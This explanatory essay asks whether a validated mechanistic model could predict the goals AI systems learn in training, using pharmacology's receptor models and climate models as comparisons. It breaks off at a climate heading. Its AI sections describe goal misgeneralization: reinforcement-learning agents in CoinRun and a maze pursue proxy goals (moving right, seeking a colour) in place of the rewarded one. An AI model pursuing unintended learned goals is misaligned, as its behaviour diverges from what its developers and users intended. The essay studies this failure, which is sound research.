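# The lack of a validated mechanistic model of learned goals in AI systems

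## Trained goals, mechanistic models and validation

A mechanistic model of learned goals would let researchers derive the goals an AI system will pursue from the way developers train it. Researchers have proposed partial accounts, but no one has shown that any of them predicts the goals of the most capable current systems. By comparison, a pharmacologist can often work out from a drug's dose how much of it will bind to its target in the body and what response will follow. A climate scientist can compute how a change in the atmosphere will alter temperature and weather, and can check the result against observations. Whether a similar model exists for the goals of AI systems, or could exist, depends partly on how these systems are created and partly on what counts as "mechanistic" and "validated".

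### How developers train an AI system

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large collections of simple processing units loosely inspired by brain neurons. The strengths of the connections between units are called weights, and the largest models have trillions of them. A training program sets the weights automatically, adjusting them slightly each time the network's output misses some target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides this work into stages. The whole sequence, with its data and rewards, is called the training pipeline.

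In pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous body of text, and often images and sound as well. For text, the network takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The program then computes a single number, the loss, which is larger the lower the probability the network assigned to the word or fragment that actually follows. In a procedure called gradient descent, the program works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, and moves all the weights a little in that direction. Repeating this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

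Next, supervised fine-tuning repeats the same procedure on a smaller set of examples that developers choose for a purpose, such as good answers to users' questions. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, needs no correct answer to copy. The model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and the program adjusts the weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, called the reward, sometimes reflects which of several answers people prefer. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often assign the score by checking whether the answer is correct.

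People tend to picture a reward as something the system receives and comes to want. The arithmetic contains nothing of the kind. In one common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question. The program takes each answer's reward r, subtracts the group's average reward m, and divides by the spread s, which gives the answer's advantage:

A = (r − m) / s

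Suppose two of four answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other two earn 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The program then changes the network's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. It does not use these rewards again. The update changes the network slightly, but no step writes a description of the reward into it.

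The change also affects features of the answers that nobody meant to reward. If the right answers happened to be politely worded, the same update makes polite wording more likely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this effect in a toy model with a finite set of actions, trained with GRPO. The reward depended on a hidden measure of each action's quality, and the actions also carried a trait that correlated with quality but never entered the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. A trait that none of the available actions displayed could not change, so which traits a reward can make more common depends on what earlier training has made possible.

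Reinforcement learning may change a model's weights in a simpler way than the size of the network suggests. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, isolated the single dominant direction of this change and found that it alone recovered over 99% of the gain in reasoning performance. The finding concerns how well a model reasons and does not establish which goals the model will use its reasoning to pursue.

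### Why a reward does not fix a goal

The standard illustration uses the video game CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play it from the pixels on the screen, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In all the training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The resulting agent (a system that acts in an environment) played these levels well. When the team put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end.

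The reward was correctly specified, because the agent received it only for collecting coins. In situations unlike those in training (out of distribution), the agent kept its skills but used them for something other than collecting coins. Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization. Researchers disagree about what counts as a goal in a trained system, but for CoinRun it is enough to define a learned goal roughly as an outcome that the system tends to bring about across varied situations.

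The failure arose because two rewards coincide on every training level. The agent earns the actual reward, R, by reaching the coin, and would earn an imaginary reward, R′, by reaching the right-hand end. Training relied only on scores from those levels, which could not separate an agent that seeks coins from one that heads right. The outcome therefore depended on the inductive bias of the network and the algorithm, meaning their tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, and heading right was apparently easier to learn.

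The number of coins an agent collects can overstate how well it pursues them. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent of the same kind on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A blind rule that only moved right, with random jumps, got the coin in 55.50%, because coins often lie in the way. Armstrong and colleagues thought it plausible that the difference came from the agent's skill at avoiding hazards. Watching the agent play was more informative, because it showed the agent running past coins and, in one level, continuing to jump against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

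An agent that had learned to move right would have looked the same as one that had learned to reach the end wall, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The network also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides training. The critic's estimates peaked just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. A single training run with a single reward had therefore produced one tendency in the part of the network that chose actions and a different one in the part that estimated future reward, and neither tendency had to do with coins.

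In another of their experiments, the agent had to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. At test time the maze held a yellow gem and a red line instead, and the agent usually went for the gem (89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked its path). The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so one could have argued plausibly for either result in advance.

More varied training can remove this kind of ambiguity. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the experiment, found that agents could find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level. Yet when Langosco and colleagues varied the position of a piece of cheese within the upper right corner of a maze, the agent kept relying on location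 until the region was quite large. Both teams found these thresholds by training agents and observing their behaviour. A theory of goal formation would have let them predict the thresholds before training and explain why one game needs so much less variety than another.

These agents are tiny compared with a frontier language model, so the percentages do not carry over, but the ambiguity does. Langosco and colleagues point out that if complex tasks are full of proxies for the training objective, it may be very hard to predict which objectives a trained system will have. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make the same point about neural networks generally. Two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on other data. They compare AI development to industrial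 chemistry, where engineers control ingredients and conditions to obtain a product. However, chemists know the product's properties in advance, while AI developers can forecast the loss but discover most of the model's other properties only after training.

In *Position* (2026), Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI, writing with Khan and other colleagues, argues that the field is far from having a scientific theory of AI. They say researchers describe a model's behaviour in great detail after training but rarely commit beforehand to what they expect it to do. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, an essay from 2023, was more specific about goals, arguing that researchers understood little about what passes for motivations inside a language model, or about what pretraining and fine-tuning do to its internals. Models have improved enormously since then,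 and understanding has not kept up. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the executive director of the Alignment Research Center still describes the available tools for controlling how models generalise as very crude.

### Mechanistic models and fitted curves

A mechanistic model derives an outcome from a system's parts and how they interact, while a fitted curve summarises past observations and extends the pattern. Biderman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a ball in flight, and this version of their example adds numbers. Someone who filmed a few hundred vertical throws would notice that the time in the air is always about 0.2 seconds for each metre per second of launch speed, so a ball thrown at 10 metres per second returns after about 2 seconds. A physicist who knows that gravity slows the ball at a constant rate can derive the same relationship, a flight time of 2v/g, where v is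 the launch speed and g is 9.8 metres per second squared.

The two methods agree on Earth, so more throws there would not show which one rests on an understanding of the physics. On the Moon, where g is about 1.6 m/s², the fitted curve still gives 2 seconds. The physicist changes the value of g and gets about 12 seconds, which is correct. The derivation still works on the Moon because it explicitly includes g, the quantity that changed.

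Scaling laws are the best-known example of successful curve fitting in AI research. They use earlier runs to forecast a large model's final pretraining loss from its size and the computing power available. Laboratories use them to plan training and to spot runs that are going wrong. But the loss measures how well a model predicts text, and Biderman and colleagues regard extending this success to safety-relevant behaviour as an unsolved challenge. They also warn against mistaking prediction for understanding, since researchers can forecast a property by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing what drives it.

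The same gap exists for abilities that are easy to measure. *Returning to ARC* uses the example of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, solving random mathematics problems. Anyone can count how often the model succeeds, but nobody can derive that rate by analysing how it works, even though its developer can inspect every weight and every step of arithmetic. The essay notes that surprising results of this sort in physics or number theory are nearly always explained eventually. Its author thinks the same will be true of neural networks in principle, but puts the chance of finding such explanations tractably at less than even.

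Engineers can make useful predictions from measurements without knowing the mechanism behind them. The Wright brothers measured lift and drag in a wind tunnel, drew up tables, and flew long before a full theory of aerodynamics existed. Biderman and colleagues cite this example and concede that large-scale experiment and after-the-fact repair have served AI engineering well, but they argue that success at one scale gives limited guidance at the next. That seems right for goals in particular, because people most want to predict behaviour in situations that nobody has been able to observe, such as those in which a system has far more power than it had in any test.

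### Calibration, code checks and validation

Mechanistic models still contain numbers that someone has to measure or estimate, such as the value of g. Calibration means adjusting these numbers until the model's output matches known data. A good match after calibration is weak evidence for the model, because the numbers were adjusted to produce it.

Checking the code is a separate task. It tests whether the program correctly computes the model's equations, which requires no comparison with the world, so a program can pass even if the model is wrong about its subject. *General Principles for the Validation of Proarrhythmia Risk Prediction Models* (Li, Mirams and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of programmers who speed up a model that has already passed its tests. They might only need to show that the new code returns the same outputs for the same inputs, and repeat an overall evaluation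 on the old data.

Validation tests a finished model's predictions against observations that its makers did not use in building it. For the ball, estimating g from ten throws is calibration, confirming that the program returns 2v/g is a code check, and predicting the eleventh throw without adjusting g is validation. Li and colleagues describe a strict version for models that predict whether a drug will dangerously disturb the heart's rhythm. The modellers calibrated on 12 drugs, froze the model and its pass marks, and only then collected the laboratory data for 16 more. Li and colleagues prefer this to the common practice of leaving out one drug at a time from a data set that the modellers have already seen. Data that do not yet exist cannot influence the choice of model, even by accident.

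However, the word "validation" has two senses, and people often confuse them. Li and colleagues use it to mean how well a model performs a stated prediction task. They distinguish this from how faithfully the model represents the real physiological system, which they also consider important. A model can predict well without representing the system faithfully, and vice versa.

A model can predict well for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program for detecting pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray, rather than features of the disease. If pneumonia is more common at one hospital than at another, knowing the hospital helps predict the disease. The program would then be accurate on new X-rays from the same hospitals, so it could pass predictive validation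 for that task. But it represents nothing about lungs, and the information it relies on would be worthless at a hospital that was not in its training data. CoinRun is a similar case that involves a trained agent's goal. Someone who believed that such an agent's goal is whatever it was rewarded for would have predicted its path correctly on level after level, as long as the coin stayed at the right.

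A correct mechanistic model can also predict poorly if its inputs are inaccurate. The heart models take as input a measurement of how strongly a drug blocks certain channels in heart cells, and this measurement varies between laboratories, sometimes by enough to change the predicted risk markedly. A theory of goal formation could have the same problem, because it would need an accurate description of the training pipeline as input. Even a correct theory might predict no better than a guess if its user had a poor description of the training data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders generally know little about how the most advanced models are developed.

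Whether predictive accuracy or faithfulness matters more depends on how the model is used. Predictive accuracy alone can serve a regulator well on a narrow, recurring question. Faithfulness becomes more important when the model has to extrapolate beyond the cases already tested, and Li and colleagues say that agreement with known biology supports more credible extrapolation than statistics alone. A model of learned goals would be used mostly for this kind of extrapolation.

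### Four tests of a validated mechanistic model

The four tests below apply equally to drug models, climate models and goal-formation models, so that the comparison across fields is fair. A goal-formation model takes a training pipeline as input and predicts the learned goals that result.

The quantities in a mechanistic model must be measurable. Developers can record every reward and read every weight, but the goal is harder to measure. Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal definition based on whether behaviour looks more like pursuing some reward or more like running an arbitrary program. The definition worked in a small grid of squares, but they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments.

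The model must be fixed before the test, because it is easy to explain afterwards why the CoinRun agent ran right, and it would also have been easy to explain why it sought the coin if it had done that instead. Biderman and colleagues cite an example from biology of a prediction made in advance. In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the bottom of a spur nearly 30 centimetres long, and predicted that a moth with a proboscis long enough to reach it must live there. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

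A validated mechanistic model of learned goals must also predict the effects of interventions. A correlation can support good forecasts while a system stays the same, but predicting what happens when somebody changes it requires knowing the causes. Biderman and colleagues describe a modest precedent in research on language models. A team noticed that an internal representation of grammatical structure appeared suddenly during training, shortly before a jump in grammatical ability. They then manipulated when it appeared and confirmed that it caused the jump. The equivalent for goals would be to state, before training, what effect moving 2% of the coins will have.

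Finally, the model needs a stated domain of applicability, the range of cases in which its predictions have held up. As the 2023 essay on AI as a science observes, Newton's mechanics made very accurate predictions for centuries and is still used to put satellites into orbit. But it becomes inaccurate at speeds close to that of light, and the only early signs of this were slight anomalies, such as a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A model of goal formation would have to specify which networks, training methods and situations it covers. Success with small game-playing agents would not by itself show that it applies to a frontier language model.

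## Dose-response and receptor models in pharmacology

Researchers can set the dose of a drug exactly and often measure the response on a scale, which makes drug action one of the easier places in biology to build and test a mechanistic model. People wanted such a model long before they could build one. Rang (2006), in *The receptor concept*, quotes John Locke's 1690 claim that anyone who understood the mechanical properties of rhubarb, hemlock and opium could predict that rhubarb purges, hemlock kills and opium brings sleep. Receptor theory comes closer to Locke's wish than any other part of pharmacology. Its predictions are much narrower than the ones he described, but researchers have been able to check them.

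### Receptors and occupancy

A receptor is a protein on or inside a cell that changes the cell's behaviour when a particular kind of molecule binds to it. A drug that activates the receptor is an agonist, and one that binds to it without activating it is an antagonist.

The physiologist J. N. Langley proposed something of this kind in 1878, after experiments on salivation in dogs, and in 1905 he used the term "receptive substance" for whatever nicotine acted on in muscle. His student A. V. Hill put the idea into mathematical form in 1909. Drug molecules attach to free receptors faster when the drug is more concentrated, and each attached molecule has a fixed chance of coming off in any given moment. When attachment and detachment balance, the occupancy p, meaning the fraction of receptors with a drug molecule attached, is

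p = A / (A + KA)

Here A is the drug's concentration and KA, the dissociation constant, is the concentration at which the drug occupies half the receptors. A drug with a low KA has a high affinity, so it binds tightly. If KA is 1 micromolar (µM, a millionth of a mole per litre), a concentration of 1 µM fills 50% of the receptors, 9 µM fills 90% and 99 µM fills 99%. The curve flattens because each further increase in concentration raises occupancy by less.

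In 1926 the pharmacologist A. J. Clark found that the effect of acetylcholine, one of the body's signalling molecules, on a frog's heart rose with dose and then levelled off. He later concluded only that binding to receptors required fewer improbable assumptions than any alternative. His caution was reasonable, because many processes produce curves of this shape and nobody had isolated a receptor. According to *The quantification and differentiation of the drug receptor theory, c. 1910–1960* (2005), receptors were still hypothetical in the early 1960s, although the theory about them was by then thoroughly quantitative.

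A less obvious prediction, about antagonists, gave better evidence. If an antagonist competes with an agonist for the same receptors, extra agonist should overcome it. John Gaddum derived the equation for two competing drugs in 1937, and Heinz Schild turned it into a practical test ten years later. If the antagonist is present at concentration B and has a dissociation constant KB, restoring any given response, weak or strong, should take 1 + B/KB times as much agonist. When B equals KB, for example, it should take twice as much. Pharmacologists have used this method widely since. *The affinity–efficacy problem* (Higham and Colquhoun, 2024) points out that it works even where nobody knows how a tissue turns active receptors into a response, because it compares only equal responses.

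Clark had studied the same kind of antagonism without writing these equations down, which led him to a wrong conclusion. He expected a heart to recover faster from atropine, which blocks acetylcholine, if acetylcholine was present and competing for the same site. It did not, so he decided that the two drugs acted on different receptors. Rang notes that the simple competitive model does not predict the faster recovery Clark expected.

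### Efficacy and the operational model

Clark had also assumed that response is proportional to the number of receptors occupied. By the 1950s pharmacologists knew of partial agonists, drugs that never produce the full response at any concentration. Responses can also be larger than occupancy predicts. Buchwald (2019), in *A Receptor Model With Binding Affinity, Activation Efficacy, and Signal Amplification Parameters*, gives the example of histamine, which makes guinea-pig gut contract almost fully while occupying only about 2% of its receptors. The usual reason is amplification. An active receptor can set off a chain of reactions in which each stage produces far more molecules than the last. When adrenaline makes the liver release glucose, the early part of the chain alone multiplies the signal about 10,000-fold.

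In 1956 R. P. Stephenson proposed that each agonist has an efficacy as well as an affinity. Efficacy measures how much response the agonist produces once bound. He treated the response as a function of the product of efficacy and occupancy, and assumed only that this function was the same for all agonists. Colquhoun (2005) explains that the distinction mattered to drug designers because the features of a molecule that let it bind may be quite different from those that let it activate the receptor, so a chemist who alters a drug needs to know which property has changed.

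James Black and Paul Leff replaced the unspecified function with a definite one in *Operational Models of Pharmacological Agonism* (1983). They started from the observation that dose-response curves are commonly hyperbolic, meaning that they have the same shape as the occupancy curve. If binding follows Hill's equation, they deduced, the step from bound receptors to response must be hyperbolic as well. Their operational model therefore has two stages. In the first, the concentration of bound receptors, AR, depends on the total concentration of receptors, R:

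AR = R·A / (A + KA)

In the second, the response E depends on AR:

E = Emax·AR / (AR + KE)

Emax is the largest response the tissue can give to any agonist, and KE is the concentration of bound receptors that produces half of it. Black and Leff defined the ratio R/KE as τ (tau), the transducer ratio. Putting the first equation into the second gives

E = Emax·τ·A / (KA + A(1 + τ))

A high τ means that the tissue has many more receptors than the agonist needs for a half-maximal response. τ depends on both the drug and the tissue because it includes the number of receptors and the strength of downstream signaling, so the same drug can have a high τ in one organ and a low τ in another.

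At very high concentrations the response levels off at Emax·τ/(1 + τ), and it reaches half that level at a concentration of KA/(1 + τ). With KA = 1 µM and τ = 10, the maximum is 10/11 of Emax, or 91%, and the response reaches half that maximum at 1/11 µM, or about 0.09 µM. At that concentration the drug occupies only about 8% of the receptors.

Suppose an experimenter permanently disables 90% of the receptors. R falls to a tenth of its old value and nothing else changes, so τ falls from 10 to 1. The model predicts a maximum of 50% and a half-way point of 0.5 µM. The table extends the calculation in both directions, and each row has a tenth of the receptors of the row above.

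| τ | Maximum response (% of Emax) | Half-way point (µM) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.91 |

If a tissue has many spare receptors, losing most of them should have little effect on its maximum response, although the tissue will need almost ten times as much drug to produce the same response as before. Further losses should mainly lower the maximum.

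### Tests that change the number of receptors

Well before Black and Leff wrote their equation, Robert Furchgott had found this pattern using compounds that bind irreversibly to adrenaline receptors. As he disabled more of the receptors, the curve first moved towards higher concentrations, and its maximum fell only later.

Experiments of this type are necessary because an ordinary dose-response curve is not enough to determine the constants behind it. *Ligand bias in receptor tyrosine kinase signaling* (Karl, Paul and colleagues, 2021) shows that the operational model has the same mathematical form as a simple equation that describes the shape of a curve. The model has three unknowns (Emax, KA and τ), but only two values can be read from the curve, its maximum and its half-way point. If Emax in the worked example is 100 units, the maximum is 91 units. A tissue with an Emax of 136 units, a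 KA of 0.27 µM and a τ of 2 would give the same curve. After 90% of the receptors are disabled, the original tissue's maximum should drop to 50 units with a half-way point of 0.5 µM, and the alternative's to about 23 units with a half-way point of 0.23 µM.

Researchers often use this method to calibrate the model rather than to test it. *Role of protein kinase C and μ-opioid receptor (MOPr) desensitization*, a study of morphine tolerance, recorded responses in rat neurons with and without an irreversible blocker and fitted the curves jointly to obtain the constants needed for later calculations.

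Buchwald's analysis of an older experiment on rats has the same limitation. The experimenters had given the animals increasing doses of a compound that disables dopamine receptors and measured the response to an agonist. Buchwald fitted all the curves at once, using a related model with a separate constant for amplification. One value for affinity and one for amplification accounted for 99% of the variation. The affinity estimate, 19 micrograms per kilogram, was close to the 24 obtained by Furchgott's method. But the estimate of amplification was 43 with an uncertainty of 65, so the data hardly constrained it. Buchwald also chose the fraction of surviving receptors at each dose to fit the curves, so the model describes the results well, but only after the fact.

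In guinea-pig gut, two agonists, carbachol and oxotremorine, switch order in apparent potency once most of the receptors are gone. This result is more impressive because fitting a separate curve to each drug would not predict it. In Buchwald's fit, oxotremorine binds about 26 times more tightly than carbachol but has only a fifty-sixth of its efficacy, and these fixed properties account for the reversal.

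Jakubík, Randáková and colleagues (2019), in *Applications and limitations of fitting of the operational model*, varied the number of receptors by growing five cell lines for each of two receptor types. They measured the receptors directly and found that their number differed about 13-fold across the lines for one type and 28-fold for the other. How tightly the drugs bound did not depend on the number of receptors, and cells with more receptors had higher maximum responses and reached half the maximum at lower drug concentrations, all as the theory predicts.

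The model failed a quantitative check, however. Jakubík and colleagues had measured how tightly each agonist bound in separate experiments. These values, the obvious choice for KA in the model, were 100 to 1,000 times higher than the half-way points of the response curves, which implies a τ in the hundreds or more. With a τ that large, every cell line should have reached nearly the same maximum, but the maxima clearly differed. They attribute the mismatch to the binding experiments, in which the agonists attached only to receptors in an inactive shape, whereas KA in the model refers to the active one. They got a good fit by estimating KA from the response curves instead. Their explanation may well be right, but it means that the one constant they had measured independently could not be used to predict the response.

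Real curves are also often steeper or flatter than the basic equation allows, and modellers commonly add an exponent to fit them. Randáková, Nelic and Jakubík (2023), in *A critical re-evaluation of the slope factor of the operational model*, object that the usual exponent has no mechanistic basis. The exponent also distorts the other constants. For a weak agonist with τ = 0.1, raising it from 1 to 2 cuts the predicted maximum from about 9% to 1%. In some of their experiments, fitting this version of the model ranked the drugs' efficacies in the wrong order.

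At least one simple prediction of receptor theory has failed. Some receptors are themselves channels that open when a drug binds and let an electric current through. No amplifying chain links binding to current, so adding more channels should increase the maximum current without changing the concentration that produces half of it. Jarvis and Thompson (2019), in *Evidence for an effect of receptor density on ligand occupancy*, tested this in 99 frog egg cells induced to make varying numbers of one such channel. As the maximum current rose from 0.05 to 12.1 microamperes, the concentration needed for half the maximum current fell 3.7-fold. Changing the current by altering the voltage, with the number of channels held constant, had no such effect, which makes an artefact of large currents unlikely. Explanations that other researchers had offered for a similar finding, such as channels pairing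 up when crowded, did not match the shape of the curves. Jarvis and Thompson add that the common practice of rescaling every cell's curve to the same maximum would have hidden the effect.

### What affinity and efficacy refer to

Stephenson's theory also contained a mistake that went unnoticed for three decades. He assumed that experimenters could separate affinity from efficacy by measuring affinity from binding and efficacy from the response. Higham and Colquhoun explain why they generally cannot.

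Their argument uses a mechanism that José del Castillo and Bernard Katz proposed in 1957, a year after Stephenson's paper. An agonist first binds to an inactive receptor, and the occupied receptor can then change to an active shape. The constant KA describes the binding step, and a second constant, e, is the ratio of active to inactive receptors among those that have bound the drug. The drug cannot readily leave a receptor while it is active, so this change of shape increases the amount of drug bound. The concentration that fills half the receptors is therefore KA/(1 + e), and a binding experiment measures this combination instead of KA.

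Higham and Colquhoun show how large the effect can be, using agonists that all have a KA of 100 nanomolar. One with e = 1,000 fills half the receptors at 0.1 nanomolar, and one with e = 1 needs 50 nanomolar. An experimenter would see a 500-fold difference in binding and might look for the cause at the binding site, even though the binding step is the same for both agonists. In the 1980s Colquhoun asked Stephenson whether he had used "occupancy" to mean what a binding experiment measures. Stephenson said yes, which confirmed the error, and Colquhoun published the correction in 1987.

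The del Castillo–Katz mechanism gives a maximum response of e/(1 + e), and half of that maximum at a concentration of KA/(1 + e). The operational model has the same formulas, with τ in place of e. But e describes a protein changing shape, while τ compares the number of receptors with the number the tissue needs. Buchwald regards both models as incomplete, since real tissues have both amplification and receptors that change shape. Two different accounts of what happens inside a cell can thus produce the same curve, so a good fit gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

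Pharmacologists disagree about how serious this problem is. Onaran and Costa (2024), in *Why classical receptor theory, which ignores allostery, can effectively…*, argue that the equations of the shape-changing models implicitly contain the classical theory's logic, so properly made estimates of efficacy do correspond to a molecular property. If they are right, drugs can still be ranked by efficacy, which is most of what drug developers want from the theory, but the constant for the binding step would still be unknown. So far, researchers have separated binding from activation only by recording single ion channels, where they can watch one molecule open and close and measure the fraction of time it stays open. For the large family of receptors that act through intermediaries called G proteins, the simplest form of one standard mechanism has seven independent constants, six of which reflect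 some aspect of efficacy.

### A frozen model of the heart cell

The previous section described a strict validation procedure for a model of heart-rhythm risk. *Assessment of an In Silico Mechanistic Model for Proarrhythmia Risk Prediction* (Li, Ridder and colleagues, 2018) reports how the model performed.

Some drugs can cause torsade de pointes, a rare and potentially fatal heart rhythm disturbance. These drugs tend to block a potassium channel called hERG and lengthen the QT interval on the electrocardiogram, and companies test for both effects under international guidelines. The tests catch dangerous drugs but also flag many harmless ones, and companies have dropped drugs that may have carried no real risk. The Comprehensive in Vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA) is an initiative to predict torsade de pointes itself.

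The model relies on the fact that several electric currents shape each heartbeat, and their effects can cancel. Blocking hERG is dangerous by itself, but a drug that also blocks the late sodium current or the calcium current may be safe. Laboratory staff measure how strongly a drug blocks four currents in cells, then enter the results into a computer model of a human heart muscle cell. The computer model calculates the net charge that flows during a beat and averages it across concentrations from one to four times the highest free drug concentration expected in patients. This average is the drug's score. A low score means high risk, and two thresholds separate high, intermediate and low risk.

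A team of cardiologists and electrophysiologists chose 28 drugs and sorted them into the three risk groups, using public data and expert opinion. The modellers used 12 of the drugs to adjust the heart-cell model, choose the score and set the thresholds. They then fixed the model, score and thresholds. Before anyone applied the model to the other 16 drugs, the initiative's steering committee agreed on pass marks with electrophysiologists from its own working group.

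Li and colleagues ran the test on two datasets. In the manual dataset, technicians measured all the currents by hand at body temperature. The mixed dataset used the same hERG data, but an automated machine measured the other currents at room temperature. The two datasets were therefore only partly independent. The probability that the model ranked a high- or intermediate-risk drug above a low-risk one was 0.89 on the manual data (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.95) and 0.98 on the mixed data (0.93 to 1). The threshold for "excellent" was about 0.9, so the manual result fell just short. For ranking high-risk drugs above all others, the probability was 1 on the manual data and 0.94 on the mixed data. Sorting drugs into the three risk groups was harder. Of the ten ratings for classification across the two datasets, five were excellent, three good and two minimally acceptable.

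The model misranked and misclassified three drugs. On the manual data, it placed metoprolol, a low-risk drug, in the intermediate group. On the mixed data, it underestimated the risk of disopyramide, a high-risk drug, and overestimated that of domperidone, an intermediate-risk drug. Risperidone and clozapine, both intermediate-risk, fell mostly in the low-risk range on the mixed data, as risperidone did on the manual data. The model still rated them as more dangerous than most of the low-risk drugs.

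None of the three outright errors occurred on both datasets, which suggests that they came from the laboratory measurements. The manual method found weaker block of the late sodium current for 25 of the 28 drugs, and this current accounts for the errors on metoprolol and disopyramide. But Li and colleagues also list effects that the model leaves out, such as interactions with other medicines and the active substance that the body makes from risperidone. They could not tell how much these omissions mattered.

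Li and colleagues compared the CiPA score with two older scores calculated from the same heart-cell model, leaving out one of the 28 drugs at a time. The CiPA score put pairs of drugs from different risk groups in the right order about 93% to 94% of the time, against 89% to 90% for the older scores. On the mixed data, however, both older scores were better at separating high-risk drugs from the rest. Statistical formulas that used the channel measurements without a model of the cell did worse overall than the CiPA score. This suggests that simulating the cell improves the predictions, although the size of the improvement is uncertain with so few drugs.

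The test was carefully designed, but it used only 16 drugs, which is a small sample. The correct answers were expert judgements about medicines whose clinical record was already public. The model derives a cell's electrical behaviour from its parts, but the step from that behaviour to a patient's risk is fitted, because a regression on the 12 training drugs set the boundaries between risk groups.

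### Medicines without a mechanism

Regulators do not require a known mechanism before they approve a drug, and some drugs in use still have no agreed explanation. Aspirin had been on sale for some seventy years when John Vane showed, in 1971, that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about how they cause unconsciousness. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder since the middle of the twentieth century without an agreed account of why it works. They measure lithium in the blood and adjust the dose to keep it within a range that experience has shown to be effective and tolerable. This requires a reliable dose-response relationship, which researchers can establish by observation without knowing the mechanism.

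Researchers have to observe an effect before they can model it, though, and people may be harmed in the process. Drug companies sold thalidomide as a sedative from 1957, and doctors also gave it for morning sickness. By late 1961 physicians in Germany and Australia had connected it with severe limb defects in newborns, and it came off the market in most countries. The drug affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. The doctors identified the cause without knowing the mechanism, and the molecular target remained unknown until 2010, when Takumi Ito, Hiroshi Handa and colleagues found that thalidomide binds to the protein cereblon. In 2018 researchers showed that the drug makes cereblon mark another protein, SALL4, for destruction. People with a faulty SALL4 gene can have similar limb defects. No model of the 1950s could have included this pathway, since nobody knew its parts existed.

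The developers of TGN1412 knew the drug's target but still misjudged the response. The drug was an antibody that activated immune cells through a receptor called CD28. In March 2006, six healthy men in London received one five-hundredth of the dose per kilogram of body weight that monkeys had tolerated. Within hours, all six had a massive release of inflammatory molecules and needed intensive care as their organs began to fail, though all survived. Later calculations suggested that the dose had occupied around 90% of the men's CD28 receptors, so it was large in terms of receptor occupancy. Occupancy would not have explained why the monkeys tolerated the drug, however. Researchers later found that certain immune memory cells carry CD28 in humans but lack it in the species used for testing. European regulators responded by advising companies to consider the lowest dose likely to have any biological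 effect when choosing a first human dose, and to use estimates of receptor occupancy to calculate it.

Pharmacology has good mechanistic models of particular steps between a dose and its effect, and researchers have tested several of them by changing a quantity that the model includes, such as the number of working receptors. It also has a model of heart rhythm that passed a test specified in advance. No general model predicts everything a new molecule will do in a human body, so companies still have to run clinical trials. Even the successful models require that someone has already found the relevant receptor or channel and worked out how to measure it.

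## Climate models and their tests against observations

Because there is only one Earth, climate scientists have relied on mechanistic models of it rather than clinical trials. They built the models from physics that other researchers had already tested in laboratories, then compared the models' predictions with what the atmosphere and oceans later did. The models have predicted the planet's average temperature well, but have been less accurate on winds, rain and regional climate.

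### Physics and approximations

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid of boxes, and most current models do the same for the ocean. For each box, the program applies the laws of conservation of energy, mass and momentum, which come from physics rather than from a curve fitted to past temperatures. It also calculates how much radiation the air absorbs and emits. The program then moves forward by a short interval, often less than an hour, and repeats the calculation until it has simulated years or centuries.

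The boxes are much larger than many of the processes that affect climate. *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* (Hansen, Sato and colleagues, 1996) describes a model from the early 1980s with nine layers of boxes, each 8 degrees of latitude by 10 of longitude, or roughly 900 by 1,100 kilometres at the equator. Current global models commonly use boxes about 100 kilometres wide, which are still far too large to represent a single cloud. Modellers therefore write a formula, called a parameterisation, that estimates the combined effect of all the clouds in a box from its average temperature, humidity and wind. The form of the formula is based on physics, but some of its constants are uncertain. Modellers calibrate, or tune, these constants until the simulated climate resembles the real one in chosen respects, such as how much sunlight the planet reflects.

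Modellers often run their models over past decades and compare the results with the temperature record. But *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) points out that modellers do not always develop these simulations independently of model tuning, so forecasts of later years are a better test.

### Warming from doubled carbon dioxide

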